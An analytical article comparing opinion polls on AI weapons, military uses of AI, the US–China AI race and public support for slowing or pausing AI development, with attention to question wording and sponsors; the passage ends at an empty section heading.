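*American Views on AI, National Security in 5 Charts*, by Vigers and Lall, describes two questions Gallup asked about AI weapons. Gallup asked whether people supported or opposed the United States developing AI-enabled autonomous weapons for military conflicts with other countries. It also asked them to consider other nations developing such weapons first. In August 2018, Brookings, a Washington research institution, had asked 2,000 American internet users a similar pair of questions: whether AI technologies should be developed for warfare, and whether they should be "if we know adversaries already are developing them".

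| | Support | Oppose | Unsure |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Gallup 2025, no rival mentioned** | 39% | 48% | 13% |
| **Gallup 2025, other nations develop them first** | 53% | 32% | 15% |
| **Brookings 2018, no rival mentioned** | 30% | 39% | 32% |
| **Brookings 2018, adversaries are developing them** | 45% | 25% | 30% |

Support for AI weapons rose from 39 per cent in Gallup's first question to 53 per cent in its second, which mentioned a rival. If the same people answered both questions, at least 14 in every 100 switched to support, and more did if anyone switched the other way. Axios' *Many oppose AI weapons — until China builds them* reports that strong support also rose, by 13 points to 25 per cent.

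The Axios headline exaggerates the change. Gallup asked about other nations in general, not China specifically. Unless many people switched from support to opposition, almost three-quarters of those who supported the weapons in the second question had already supported them in the first, and about two-thirds of the original opponents stayed opposed. A minority of people want AI weapons only if a rival has them, but there are enough of them to turn a plurality against the weapons into a majority for them.

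The Gallup and Brookings surveys isolate the effect of a rival's actions better than Zhang and Dafoe's 2018 experiment did. In each survey, the two questions differ mainly in what the rival does, whereas everyone in the experiment had already read that a race was under way. Support shifted by almost the same amount in both surveys, although they took place seven years apart and used different wording.

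But neither was a survey experiment, so some of the shift may come from respondents guessing what the pollster wanted. The same may be true of the poll by America's New Majority Project.

In the same survey, 87 per cent thought it at least somewhat likely that foreign governments would use AI to attack the United States within 20 years, so many of the 39 per cent who supported the weapons when first asked may already have been thinking of a rival. If so, the 14-point shift understates how much of the support depends on a rival.

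The figures are also more than a year old, and predate both the Pentagon's public dispute with Anthropic over military uses of its models and the 2026 American air strikes on Iran, which reportedly relied on AI to select targets. Gallup ran a new survey of 3,152 adults in June 2026, but its summary, *SCSP American Priorities for AI* (2026), concentrated on AI use, trust and training.

### Why one country's answers can't show a spiral

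Gallup measured only how the American public responds to one hypothetical step in a possible arms race. The next step would depend on how the Chinese public responds, and nobody has asked them the same two questions.

Suppose each government builds AI weapons only if most of its citizens support it. Among Americans, 39 per cent support building them if China does not, and 53 per cent if China does. The Chinese percentages below are invented.

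| Chinese support if the US holds back | Chinese support if the US builds | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 39% | 53% | Both hold back or both build, and either situation can last |
| 60% | 60% | China builds and the United States follows |
| 30% | 40% | Neither builds |

Only the first row resembles a security dilemma, because each public would accept restraint if it could be sure of the other's. In the second row, only the American public reacts to its rival, so American reassurance wouldn't reduce Chinese support for AI weapons. Gallup's results are consistent with all three rows.

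Even the first row shows only whether each country starts a programme. A spiral also requires people to keep supporting more or better weapons as the rival adds to its own, and neither Gallup nor Brookings asked about that.

### Building a weapon and using it

Many Americans support research on AI-controlled weapons but not their deployment. In February 2026 the polling firm Morning Consult asked 1,976 American adults about such weapons for the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a think tank. According to ITIF's *Most Americans Say Tech Companies Should Be Allowed to Set AI Limits* (2026), 21 per cent wanted to develop and deploy them, 49 per cent wanted research without deployment and 13 per cent opposed even research.

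The poll also included a statement close to the idea of matching a rival: that the United States should research and develop these weapons to understand the technology and defend against enemies who might use them, even if it chose not to deploy them. Seventy-one per cent agreed. That is almost the same as the 70 per cent who had chosen either research or deployment, so mentioning enemies may have won over few people who opposed research altogether. Republicans were only 7 points more likely than Democrats to agree with the defensive statement, compared with 19 points more likely to want deployment.

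Some of Gallup's 53 per cent may therefore want to keep a weapons programme in reserve without deploying any weapons. A rival could easily miss the difference, because a laboratory that studies autonomous weapons to defend against them looks much like one that develops them for use. Many Americans would also accept limits on every country, since the Program for Public Consultation's *Americans on Regulating Artificial Intelligence (AI)* found that 74 per cent favoured working towards a treaty banning such weapons.

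### Six military uses of AI in China and the United States

In *Beyond Killer Robots*, Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch (2026) surveyed 9,000 people about military AI, 1,000 in each of nine countries, including the United States and China. They ran the survey between late January and early March 2026 and registered their predictions beforehand. The respondents came from an online panel run by the polling firm Ipsos, with quotas for age, gender and region.

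Respondents rated six uses of AI from 1 (not at all appropriate) to 7 (completely appropriate). Three uses involve lethal force and three don't, and within each group the AI's role grows from analysis to acting on its own.

| Use of AI | China | United States |
|---|---|---|
| **Not lethal** | | |
| Analysing satellite images to find enemy supply routes | 5.50 | 5.22 |
| Recommending safe evacuation routes during combat | 5.47 | 5.15 |
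| Controlling drones that disrupt enemy communications | 5.52 | 4.99 |
| **Lethal** | | |
| Identifying possible targets for future air strikes | 5.41 | 4.85 |
| Suggesting attack options from real-time data | 5.40 | 4.83 |
| A defence system that finds and destroys enemy units without human intervention | 4.98 | 4.31 |
| **Average of all six** | 5.39 | 4.88 |

All these averages are above 4, the middle of the scale. The autonomous defence system was the least popular use in all nine countries, but its average fell below 4 only in the United Kingdom. Americans were more divided about it than the Chinese, with a standard deviation of 1.97 points compared with 1.43.

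Chinese respondents rated every use more highly, and the gap was widest for the autonomous system. In *Mind over Metal*, Rosendorf, Smetana and colleagues also found more support for autonomous weapons in China than in the United States, Brazil or Germany. But in a December 2018 Ipsos poll, reported in *Six in Ten (61%) Respondents Across 26 Countries Oppose the Use* (2019), 60 per cent of Chinese respondents opposed the use of fully autonomous weapons, compared with 52 per cent of Americans. Opinion may have changed since then, but the questions were also worded differently. A defence system that destroys enemy units on a battlefield sounds more acceptable than an autonomous weapon with no stated purpose.

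The half-point gap between the two countries' overall averages is approximate, because statistical checks suggested that people in different countries may use the scale differently. The averages also probably overstate support, and more so in the United States. For any given use, about a fifth of Americans gave no rating, compared with less than a tenth of Chinese respondents. Across the nine countries, people who rated none of the six uses tended to see less benefit in AI and to object more to lethal autonomy.

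Chinese respondents may also have felt some pressure to approve of anything the military does. They rated their own country 6.17 out of 7 for behaving responsibly in the world, while Americans rated theirs 4.64.

### What goes with support for military AI

Jungherr and colleagues tested whether people judge military AI as they judge AI in general, as a question of whether machines should be allowed to kill, or as a matter of military power and foreign threats. For each attitude, the table shows how many points a person's rating differed on the seven-point scale if they were one standard deviation higher on that attitude and the same on the others.

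| Attitude | All six uses | Autonomous defence system only |
|---|---|---|
| **AI benefits society** | +0.63 | +0.74 |
| **Military force is sometimes necessary** | +0.23 | +0.13 |
| **AI is risky for society** | +0.13 | +0.19 |
| **International rules and cooperation work** | +0.13 | +0.05 |
| **Trust in China, Russia and the United States** | −0.03 | +0.11 |
| **Machines must not make life-and-death decisions** | −0.02 | −0.17 |

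General optimism about AI mattered most by far. Objections to lethal autonomy had no detectable effect on ratings of the six uses as a group. They lowered ratings of the autonomous system, but mattered much less than optimism even there. Americans gave an average of 6.05 to the statement that machines should never decide about life and death without human control, but rated the autonomous system slightly above the middle of the scale. Some may have made an exception for defence, and Jungherr and colleagues expect an offensive weapon would have provoked more principled opposition.

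Optimism about AI could also explain much of the gap between the two countries in support for military AI. Each extra point on the scale of AI's expected benefits was associated with 0.45 points more support, and the Chinese average on that scale was 0.69 points higher than the American one (5.24 against 4.55). Multiplying the two gives 0.31 points, or about three-fifths of the gap in support. The more favourable Chinese view of military force would add only about 0.06 points. These estimates assume that the associations are causal.

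The geopolitical results are harder to reconcile with Gallup's. Jungherr and colleagues did not find that Americans who distrusted China were more supportive of military AI, or that Chinese respondents who distrusted the United States were. Both patterns would be expected if people wanted military AI because they feared a rival. Americans who trusted their own country more did tend to be more supportive. In Finland, Germany, Italy and Spain, where the rival was Russia, people who distrusted Russia also tended to be more supportive.

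This doesn't refute Gallup's evidence of matching, because respondents were given six scenarios that involve an enemy but were never told that the enemy has AI. Someone who distrusts China may not think about Chinese weapons unless asked about them. The analysis also compares people with equally hawkish views, which may hide part of the effect of distrust. Still, the result suggests that support for military AI has other sources when nobody mentions a rival's programme.

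In an experiment by Rosendorf and colleagues, some respondents read about a terrorist group and others about an aggressive state. The Peace Research Center Prague's *Does the public support the usage of autonomous weapons?* reports that the type of enemy made no significant difference, whereas information about the risk of hitting the wrong target had similar effects in all four countries. Rosendorf and colleagues, too, asked about the use of a weapon and did not test whether people want to match an enemy's arsenal.

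### Why people who see more risk are more supportive

People who saw more risk in AI were slightly more supportive of its military uses, the opposite of what Jungherr and colleagues had predicted. If two people had the same view of AI's benefits but were two points apart on the risk scale, the more worried person's support would be about 0.2 points higher.

One explanation is the security dilemma. Someone who thinks AI is dangerous, and expects other countries to use it anyway, may conclude that their own country needs it too. Jungherr and colleagues cite DiGiuseppe, Paula and Rommel's *AI on the Battlefield?* (2025), based on a survey of 2,500 Americans, among research linking support for AI weapons to competition and adversaries' behaviour. The link with perceived risk was also somewhat stronger for the autonomous system than for the non-lethal uses, as one would expect if people were thinking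 about what an enemy might use against them.

But the risk questions were about unemployment, losing control over our lives, voter manipulation and threats to humanity's existence, and none mentioned a foreign country. Someone worried about losing a job to AI has no obvious reason to want it in the army. The link was also fairly consistent across countries, although Italy and Taiwan face very different levels of danger from their neighbours.

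Another explanation is that people who rate AI's risks highly think AI is powerful. They may expect it to greatly affect both the economy and warfare, and some may know more about it. This better explains the link with unemployment and elections. The survey didn't measure how much attention people pay to AI, so it can't confirm this explanation.

The question format could also produce a positive link between perceived risk and support. People who habitually agree or choose high numbers, a possible problem in the 2018 survey too, would score high on AI's risks, its benefits and support for its military uses. This habit might also explain why people with more confidence in international rules were more supportive, when Jungherr and colleagues had predicted the opposite. Objections to lethal autonomy even had a small positive link with support for the non-lethal uses, which is odd unless the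 habit was part of the cause.

The security dilemma is therefore a possible explanation of the risk result, but not the most convincing one. An experiment could test it by telling a random half of respondents that a rival already has the system. If fear of the rival explains the result, the news should raise support most among people who consider AI dangerous.

### How far weapons can stand for frontier AI

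In the nine-country survey, optimism about AI was the best predictor of support for military AI, which suggests that attitudes to the two may be connected. But people can want different policies for each, as Gallup's respondents did. In *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security*, Vigers and Lall report that 80 per cent wanted the government to keep rules on AI safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly, and only 9 per cent preferred speed. Since 53 per cent would match another country's AI weapons, at least 33 per cent of Americans must hold both views.

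That combination is reasonable. A weapon has an obvious military purpose, and having one may deter an enemy from using its own. It is less clear what matching a rival's frontier AI would mean, since frontier AI can write software, tutor children and design a cyber attack. A country that hurried to match it might also build a system it couldn't control, and that danger would be just as great if the rival faced it too. But frontier AI doesn't always raise the moral objection to letting a machine kill, so some people who reject autonomous weapons might accept a race in general-purpose systems.

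Mentioning a rival may shift opinion by a similar amount on different AI questions, even when the level of support differs. In Gallup's poll, it raised support for AI weapons by 14 points, from 39 per cent to a majority. In the poll by America's New Majority Project, support for rapid AI development also rose by 14 points once people had considered China taking the lead, but it started at 19 per cent and remained far short of a majority. The match between the two increases is partly luck, since the questions were so different.

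## What Americans say about leading China and about slowing down

Pollsters have asked Americans about AI in general far more often than about AI weapons. In polls from 2025 and 2026, most Americans thought it at least somewhat important for their country to lead in AI, but most also thought AI was developing too fast. When pollsters made people choose between caution and speed, large majorities usually chose caution, though in one poll the public split. Opinion may have shifted over those two years, but question wording seems to explain most of the differences between polls. None of these polls is a survey experiment, so comparing them can only suggest how a particular phrase affects the answers.

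### How many want to lead

In spring 2025 RAND surveyed 2,000 members of its American Life Panel and weighted their answers to represent the population. It asked them to rate how important it was for the United States to lead the world in developing and using AI, from 0 (unimportant) to 10 ("critical to U.S. national interest"). Thirty-seven per cent answered 10, and 72 per cent answered 6 or higher. The answers were almost identical when RAND asked how concerned they would be if China became the world leader.

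The same attitude looked much weaker a year later. For *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026), Pew Research Center surveyed 3,488 adults from its probability panel from 22 to 28 June 2026. Pew asked how important it was, if at all, for the United States "to be the world's leader in developing artificial intelligence", and 43 per cent called this extremely or very important.

Most of the gap between 72 and 43 per cent comes from which answers each organisation counted in its headline figure. Pew Research Center's *Topline questionnaire* (2026) shows that another 34 per cent chose "somewhat important", so including them would have raised its figure to 77 per cent. In the RAND survey, about 45 per cent answered 9 or 10, so counting only those answers would have brought its figure close to Pew's 43 per cent. The scales are too different to show whether opinion changed between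 the two surveys.

RAND said that a majority saw American leadership as crucial. That is a generous reading, because a rating of 6 is just above the middle of the scale and only the 37 per cent who answered 10 chose the rating labelled "critical". RAND also concluded that the public appears to consider winning the AI race a top national priority, but it had not asked people to compare leadership with any other goal.

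For AP-NORC's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026), the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC asked 2,140 adults from a probability panel how important several goals should be in the government's approach to AI. The survey ran from 24 to 28 September 2026. Ortutay and Sanders (2026) report in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* that about eight in ten said it was extremely or very important to keep AI under human control, and about as many said so of protecting workers. Most gave the same rating to limiting environmental harm and to economic growth. About half did so for promoting innovation, and slightly fewer for competing with China.

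Respondents could have rated every goal highly, but competition with China came last because many cared less about it. One interviewee, a teacher in Utah, objected to the reasoning behind matching a rival, which she summed up as "they're doing it, so we have to do it".

The September figure, "slightly under half", is close to the 43 per cent in June. The questions were worded differently, but both probability panels show that a large minority of Americans attach great importance to leading or competing in AI. Many others would like their country to be ahead but don't feel strongly about it.

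People can also accept competition as a reason to build advanced AI without wanting to hurry. Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025) reports a survey of 2,000 adults, recruited by text message and from a panel between 29 September and 5 October 2025. The polling firm ran the survey for the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns for limits on advanced AI. Respondents read about "Expert-level AI", meaning autonomous systems that match skilled human experts across a wide range of tasks.

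Sixty per cent called competing with other countries a good reason to develop such systems, and 17 per cent called it a bad one. Competition ranked sixth of seven possible benefits, far behind curing diseases at 83 per cent. Nearly three-quarters of the same sample supported slow, heavily regulated development, so at least about a third must have held both views.

### Who Americans think is ahead

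How much people worry about the lead might depend on whether they think their country has it. Two polls taken seven months apart had opposite results on whether the United States or China was ahead. Pew Research Center asked which country was more advanced in developing AI. For the *National Tracking Poll* (2025) of TechNet, a technology trade association, Morning Consult asked 1,978 registered voters from 22 to 24 November 2025 who was "leading the race in the development and implementation of artificial intelligence".

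| Who is ahead | TechNet, November 2025 | Pew Research Center, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| **United States** | 48% | 12% |
| **China** | 25% | 36% |
| **About equal** | Not offered | 18% |
| **Another country** | 2% | Not offered |
| **Not sure** | 25% | 33% |

The different answer options explain only part of this. If everyone who called the two countries equal in June had chosen the United States instead, along with enough of the unsure to bring the unsure share down to 25 per cent, the share choosing the United States would still be only 38 per cent. To account for the rest, about ten more people in every hundred would have had to switch from China to the United States.

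Opinion may have changed over the winter and spring, and registered voters may differ from adults in general. Earlier questions could also have affected the answers. Shortly before saying who was ahead, respondents to the TechNet poll said how confident they felt using tools like ChatGPT, Google Gemini and Claude, all of which are American. The word "implementation" could also have made people think of products they use every day, and "developing" of laboratories, which most people know less about.

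The June survey is the better guide because it used a probability panel and let respondents call the countries equal. Its results also fit Zhang and Dafoe's 2018 survey, in which Americans rated Chinese AI research slightly above their own. But a third of the June respondents said they weren't sure, so many of the others were probably guessing.

In the Pew Research Center figures, the groups more likely to think China is ahead were less likely to care about American leadership, the opposite of what we would expect if fear of being behind made people want to lead. Forty-three per cent of Democrats put China ahead, compared with 30 per cent of Republicans, but Democrats were less likely to consider American leadership very important. Women were also more likely than men to put China ahead (41 against 31 per cent) and less likely to care about leading. Within each group, however, the people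 who think China is ahead could still be the ones who care more about leading. Republicans may also have been reluctant to say that the country was behind under a Republican president.

### Slowing down or stopping

In the AP-NORC survey, 64 per cent of adults said that AI in the United States was developing too fast, 8 per cent said too slowly, and about a quarter thought the pace was right. In an Economist/YouGov poll in May, 71 per cent had said "too fast", according to Tech Newsday's *Majority of Americans say AI is moving too fast, poll finds* (2026). YouGov's panel consists of volunteers, which may account for some of the difference.

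People who think AI is developing too fast may disagree about policy, since some might want companies to test their products for another month and others might want them to stop altogether. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) found in September that Americans wanted to slow development but not stop it.

The share of people who favour a halt depends heavily on the other options a poll offers. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a national survey of adults released on 30 September, offered four options for what American AI companies should do. Thirty per cent chose to "stop developing powerful AI systems until their safety can be evaluated", and 47 per cent chose to slow down.

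Politico polled more than 2,000 adults the same month. Landymore (2026) reports in *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* that 48 per cent agreed AI was now advanced enough to justify an outright pause. The opposing view was that companies should continue building powerful AI because of its potential benefits. In the Bryson Gillette survey, where people rated each approach separately, just under two-thirds supported an immediate pause until safety was proven.

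| How people could respond | Poll | Support for stopping or pausing |
|---|---|---|
| **Choose one of four options, including slowing down** | Quinnipiac University Poll, September 2026 | 30% |
| **Favour a pause or continued building** | Politico Poll, September 2026, as reported by Landymore | 48% |
| **Rate a pause on its own** | Bryson Gillette, autumn 2025 | Just under two-thirds |

These questions differ in other ways, but the pattern is consistent with many people wanting something milder than a halt. Such people would choose to slow down when that is an option, and some would accept a pause when the alternative is to carry on as before. When asked to rate a pause as one of several ideas, they would not have to choose between them.

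When people rate each policy separately, majorities can support policies that conflict. Among respondents who worked in AI or machine learning, 52 per cent supported unrestricted development. An even larger share supported heavily regulated development, so at least a few of them supported both. The high support for a pause probably also includes people who would not choose one if they had to pick a single policy.

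The desire to slow down was not just a reaction to the news around the time of the September polls, though that news could have made people more cautious than usual. Landymore describes how a researcher had just quit Anthropic, accusing the company of "gambling with our lives", and how its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called on American AI companies to slow down together. The YouGov poll had already found an even larger majority worried about the pace in May, and the share of Americans in the Quinnipiac University Poll who expected AI to do them more harm than good, 53 per cent in September, had hardly changed since March.

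### When caution has a price

To find out whether people accept risk in order to lead, a pollster has to make them choose between speed and something else. Fox News (2025) polled 1,001 registered voters from 12 to 15 December 2025, picking them at random from a national voter file and interviewing three-quarters of them by phone. It asked whether the top priority for American policy on AI should be "Rapid advancement to maintain a global lead ahead of China and other nations" or "Careful development to address potential risks and effects within the United States".

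The AI Policy Institute's *AI Crosstabs* (2026) contains a similar choice. The institute, which advocates stronger oversight of AI, polled 1,007 likely voters from web panels on 10 and 11 June 2026. Respondents were told that some leaders wanted American companies to "stay ahead of foreign competitors", while some officials worried about releasing the most advanced models without review. They then chose between helping American companies develop AI quickly, without new review requirements, and having the federal government check advanced models for serious risks before release.

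Change Research asked 2,702 registered voters between 3 and 7 April 2026 whether they wanted stricter rules even if this might give China the lead in AI. In September, the Politico Poll found respondents "split on whether it's acceptable to slow down and potentially fall behind" to reduce the risk that AI could destroy humanity, as quoted in *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations* (Goddard, 2026). The Quinnipiac University Poll asked about requiring AI companies to meet independent safety standards, even if this slowed development.

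| Poll | Stated cost of caution | Mention of a rival | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Quinnipiac University Poll, September 2026** | Slower AI development | None | 86% for standards, 9% against |
| **Fox News, December 2025** | None | China, in the option for speed | 80% careful, 19% rapid |
| **AIPI, June 2026** | None | "Foreign competitors", in the introduction | 69% safety review, 19% speed |
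| **Change Research, April 2026** | Possibly losing the lead | China | Majority for stricter rules |
| **Politico Poll, September 2026, as reported by Goddard** | Possibly falling behind | Implied | Split |

The most lopsided results come from questions in which caution means giving up nothing that most people mind losing. In the AP-NORC survey that same month, 64 per cent of adults thought AI was developing too fast. For them, "even if it slows down" describes an additional benefit. The same applies to Gallup's 2025 question about keeping safety rules even if AI developed more slowly.

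Fox News mentioned China in its question but didn't tell voters that careful development would let China get ahead, so a voter could choose careful development and still believe the United States would stay in front. The two answers also contrast a goal abroad with problems "within the United States", and voters that month were mostly thinking about problems at home. Only 2 per cent said foreign policy was the issue President Trump should pay more attention to, while 42 per cent said high prices. The phrase "maintain a global lead" would also make little sense to anyone who thought China was already ahead.

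The same public can favour caution by a large majority or split almost evenly, depending on how the question is worded. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 20 per cent of people want speed whatever happens, 45 per cent want caution even if the country falls behind, and 35 per cent want caution only if the country keeps its lead. If the question doesn't mention falling behind, 80 per cent would choose caution. If it says the country may fall behind, 45 per cent would choose caution and 55 per cent would choose speed.

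Some evidence suggests that this conditional group exists. In the poll by America's New Majority Project, support for limits on AI fell sharply after people considered China becoming the world leader.

The Change Research result is harder to fit to this explanation, since the firm told voters that caution might lose the country its lead and most still chose caution. But the firm's summary gives no percentages, and a majority as small as 53 per cent would be hard to distinguish from an even split. The questions also asked about different things. Voters can support stricter rules while doubting that the rules would lose the country its lead, perhaps because they expect safer products to sell better. It is harder to believe that slowing down would make no difference to the race.

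An earlier Change Research survey of 2,299 registered voters, in March 2025, found that a majority also wanted to keep America's lead and slow China's AI development. Yet a majority preferred stricter rules even if these made American companies less competitive. Like the respondents who saw competition as a good reason to build expert-level AI, these voters wanted the lead, but not unconditionally.

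Mentioning a competitor seems to matter much less than saying that caution would help one. Right after its question about foreign competitors, AIPI asked the same people a similar question that mentioned only red tape and slower American innovation. In the first question, 69 per cent chose a formal safety review and 19 per cent chose light-touch oversight, compared with 68 and 20 per cent in the second. Asking the same people makes this a better comparison than one between different polls, but some may have tried to keep their second answer consistent with their first.

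The gap between the Fox News and AIPI results comes mostly from undecided respondents. Fox offered two answers and recorded only 1 per cent as not knowing. AIPI also offered "not sure", which 12 per cent chose. Among AIPI respondents who chose a side, 78 per cent wanted safety review, close to the 80 per cent in the Fox poll who favoured careful development. AIPI's smaller majority therefore does not show more support for speed.

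In the Politico Poll, 63 per cent of people saw a real possibility that AI could destroy humanity, yet the public split over slowing down. Some may consider that possibility small, although Landymore reports that 17 per cent thought it almost certain that AI could wipe out humanity. People may also doubt that slowing down would remove the danger. If the United States slowed down but China carried on and built the dangerous system a year later, the United States would have given up its lead without saving anyone. A person who reasons this way might still back a slowdown that included China, which is why polls on agreements between the two countries can find more support for restraint.

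More Americans expect AI to harm relations with China than to improve them. In the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *AI Topline*, a survey of 1,330 people in February and March 2026, 43 per cent thought AI would harm relations over the next ten years, 5 per cent thought it would improve them, and 30 per cent were not sure.

### Party, sex and age

Republicans are keener than Democrats for the United States to lead in AI, but the two parties are closer on regulation. Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don't Want It in Charge* reports that in August 2026, 62 per cent of Democrats and 57 per cent of Republicans wanted AI strictly regulated.

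| | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| **US leadership is extremely or very important** (Pew Research Center, June 2026) | 34% | 54% |
| **AI is developing too fast** (AP-NORC, September 2026) | 76% | 54% |
| **Prefer safety review to speed** (AIPI, June 2026) | 74% | 62% |
| **Want AI strictly regulated** (Rutgers, August 2026) | 62% | 57% |
| **Want an outright pause** (Politico Poll, September 2026, Harris and Trump voters, as reported by Landymore) | 58% | 44% |

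Over half of Republicans wanted the US to lead China in AI, and over half thought AI was developing too fast. If the two surveys represent the same group of people, at least 8 per cent must hold both views, and the true figure is probably much higher. Republicans are also divided on the trade-off between staying ahead and being cautious. In Change Research's April poll, more Republicans wanted stricter rules than opposed them, even when warned that China might take the lead. But Goddard reports that in the Politico Poll, Trump's voters were especially likely to prioritize staying ahead. Republicans therefore appear to support caution, though their support looks easier to weaken.

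Attitudes to AI itself have changed along with the party in power. In late 2024, according to Rutgers, 56 per cent of Democrats and 45 per cent of Republicans had confidence in AI to act in the public interest. By August 2026, the figures were 44 per cent for Democrats and 56 per cent for Republicans. If people's views of AI depend partly on who is president, a change of president could reverse some of the party differences in the table.

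In the Pew Research Center survey, half of men considered leading extremely or very important, compared with 36 per cent of women. Men were also more willing than women to choose speed over safety review in the AIPI poll, by 25 per cent to 14 per cent, though two-thirds of men still preferred the review.

Age has a stronger effect than sex or party on whether Americans want their country to lead. Among adults under 30, 26 per cent told Pew Research Center that American leadership was extremely or very important, and 36 per cent said it was not too important or not important at all. Among people aged 65 and over, the figures were 56 and 11 per cent.

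The polls disagree on whether older people would also take more risks. In the Fox News poll, voters under 30 were more likely than average to favour a careful approach, while voters aged 65 and over were more inclined towards speed (Balara, 2025, *Voters say go slow on AI development*). The AIPI poll found the reverse, with 28 per cent of voters aged 18 to 34 choosing speed, compared with 9 per cent of those aged 65 and over.

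The two polls' results may differ because their cautious answers were worded differently. The one in the AIPI poll required the federal government to review AI models, whereas the one in the Fox poll didn't specify who should be careful. Younger voters seem to have less faith in government oversight. Balara notes that they preferred to leave regulation to the technology industry, while the oldest voters preferred Congress. In another AIPI question, 35 per cent of the youngest group wanted companies to set their own safety standards, against 15 per cent of the oldest. A young voter could easily want AI to slow down without wanting the federal government to review the models.

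If that is right, many older Americans want their country to lead and want the government to check its most advanced systems first. Whether they count as supporters or opponents of a race would then depend on whether pollsters asked about leadership or safety review.

### Polls with a sponsor

Groups with an interest in AI policy sponsored three of these polls. The AI Policy Institute and the Future of Life Institute want tighter control of AI. TechNet represents technology companies and wants a single national AI policy instead of separate state laws.

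The AIPI questionnaire favours its sponsor's position in places. The question about foreign competitors came after three others about reviewing or testing AI models, and its cautious answer mentioned cyberattacks, bioweapons and nuclear attacks. The answer favouring speed mentioned no benefit as vivid as those dangers. But the poll found less support for caution than Fox News or the Quinnipiac University Poll did, and neither of those campaigns on AI, so its sponsor's views can't be the main reason most voters chose safety review.

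The Bryson Gillette results deserve some trust for a similar reason. A campaign for limits on advanced AI gains little by publishing that 60 per cent of adults see international competition as a good reason to build it. However, respondents first had to consider the benefits and a list of serious risks, including systems that pursue their goals in harmful ways. Thinking about those risks may have made them want tighter regulation than they otherwise would.

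The more serious problem with the TechNet poll is that it had no question about whether voters would accept slower development in exchange for safety. It found that 69 per cent were at least somewhat concerned that adversaries like China "could be winning the race on artificial intelligence", and the same share worried that other countries were moving faster. Both results came from questions that suggested a threat and then measured how much it bothered people. A politician who read only these results would not learn that voters in other polls preferred caution.

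Even a long run of one-sided questions changed few minds. Early in the survey, 71 per cent of respondents preferred one national AI policy to separate state policies. Respondents then answered a dozen questions, many of them about China, struggling start-ups and conflicting state laws. When asked again, 75 per cent preferred a national policy.

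## What Chinese surveys show and leave out

Change Research and Politico asked Americans whether they would accept possibly falling behind in exchange for safer AI. No published national survey appears to have asked people in China about that tradeoff. Public First, a London consultancy, asked more than 18,000 people in 15 countries, but not in China, who leads in AI, according to the Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *China's AI models lead the global race but lack in trust*. Other surveys have asked Chinese people about the United States or about AI, but rarely about both together.

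### Safety or innovation

The conjoint experiment in *Governing Artificial Intelligence* comes closest to the missing question. In December 2025, 2,036 Chinese and 2,012 American respondents each compared nine pairs of proposals for regulating AI at work, in policing and in war. The proposals differed in three ways, and the table shows how many percentage points each feature added to the chance that a respondent would choose a proposal.

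| Feature of the proposal | China | United States |
|---|---|---|
| **Aims at people's safety, not innovation** | +1.3 | +16.8 |
| **Technology firms write the rules, not government** | −10.5 | −2.8 |
| **Rules are international, not national** | −4.0 | +0.4 |

Americans strongly preferred proposals that promoted safety over those that promoted innovation, while Chinese respondents showed little or no preference on average. The Chinese estimate has a margin of error of about 1.4 percentage points, so the average preference for safety could be zero and is unlikely to be more than 3 points. These estimates imply that Chinese respondents would choose a national, government-run proposal 58 per cent of the time if it promoted safety and 57 per cent of the time if it promoted innovation. Americans would choose it 60 per cent of the time if it promoted safety and 43 per cent of the time if it promoted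 innovation.

Carelessness doesn't explain the Chinese result, since 69 per cent of Chinese respondents passed a demanding attention check, compared with 57 per cent of Americans. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* suggests that people in China and India may want growth driven by technology. Optimism about AI could also be responsible. Across the seven countries, people who saw AI as more of an opportunity than a risk cared less about safety, and Chinese respondents were the most inclined to see an opportunity. But an average near zero can hide a divided public, because the experiment would find no preference if half of the respondents always chose safety and half always chose innovation.

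The experiment shows that the Chinese public has no strong average preference for safety over innovation, but it doesn't show whether people would accept risk for China to lead in AI. None of the proposals mentioned the United States, and a person might want innovation for the sake of better hospitals without caring which country is ahead.

### A threat with common interests

*Threat and Opportunity* (Zeller, Sexton and Liu, 2026) reports Chinese views of the United States from China Pulse, a twice-yearly online survey by The Carter Center, an American nonprofit, and Emory University. A preliminary wave in July and August 2025 had 1,428 respondents, and the first full wave, from late October to 1 January 2026, had 2,506. The share who saw the United States as a threat to China's national security rose from 61 per cent in the preliminary wave to 73 per cent in the full one. The rise is too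 large to be chance, but the preliminary wave was a pilot and may have drawn a different mix of people.

Among those who saw a threat, 83 per cent cited Taiwan and 80 per cent cited economics and trade, but only 31 per cent cited American political values.

Yet 68 per cent of respondents said that the two countries had a common interest in technological innovation, behind only trade (75 per cent) and global security (71 per cent). At least 41 per cent must therefore have seen the United States as a threat and technological innovation as a common interest. Zeller and colleagues report no question about AI, so these answers don't show that respondents support working together on it. Someone might call innovation a common interest because both economies gain from trade in computer chips, and still want China to have the better AI.

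The Chicago Council on Global Affairs and The Carter Center found similarly mixed views in a telephone survey from April to June 2025. Kafura, Smeltz and colleagues report in *Chinese Public Wants a Balanced Approach to the United States* that 83 per cent of 1,002 Chinese adults said the United States was not a friend. But 61 per cent wanted Beijing to cooperate with Washington and to limit its power, each when appropriate. Another 23 per cent preferred friendly cooperation alone, and 15 per cent wanted mainly to limit American power. When the Chicago Council asked Americans about China, 60 per cent chose the mixed approach.

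Of the people who thought China had the stronger economy, 25 per cent wanted to limit American power, against 15 per cent overall. This fits Pomeroy's argument that strength doesn't calm people, but it is only a correlation. Patriotic people may be more inclined both to rate China highly and to take a hard line.

The same survey has the nearest Chinese equivalent to the American questions about wanting to lead. In *Chinese Public Values Global Leadership More than Americans Do*, Smeltz and Dong report that 76 per cent of Chinese respondents called technology and innovation very important to their country's influence in the world, compared with 62 per cent of Americans. Among the Chinese respondents, 41 per cent wanted China to play the dominant role in world leadership, while 48 per cent preferred a shared role. When the Chicago Council last asked Americans, in 2023, 22 per cent wanted the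 United States to be dominant. The Chinese public seems at least as ambitious as the American one, but neither question was about AI or mentioned a trade-off.

### Answering an American move

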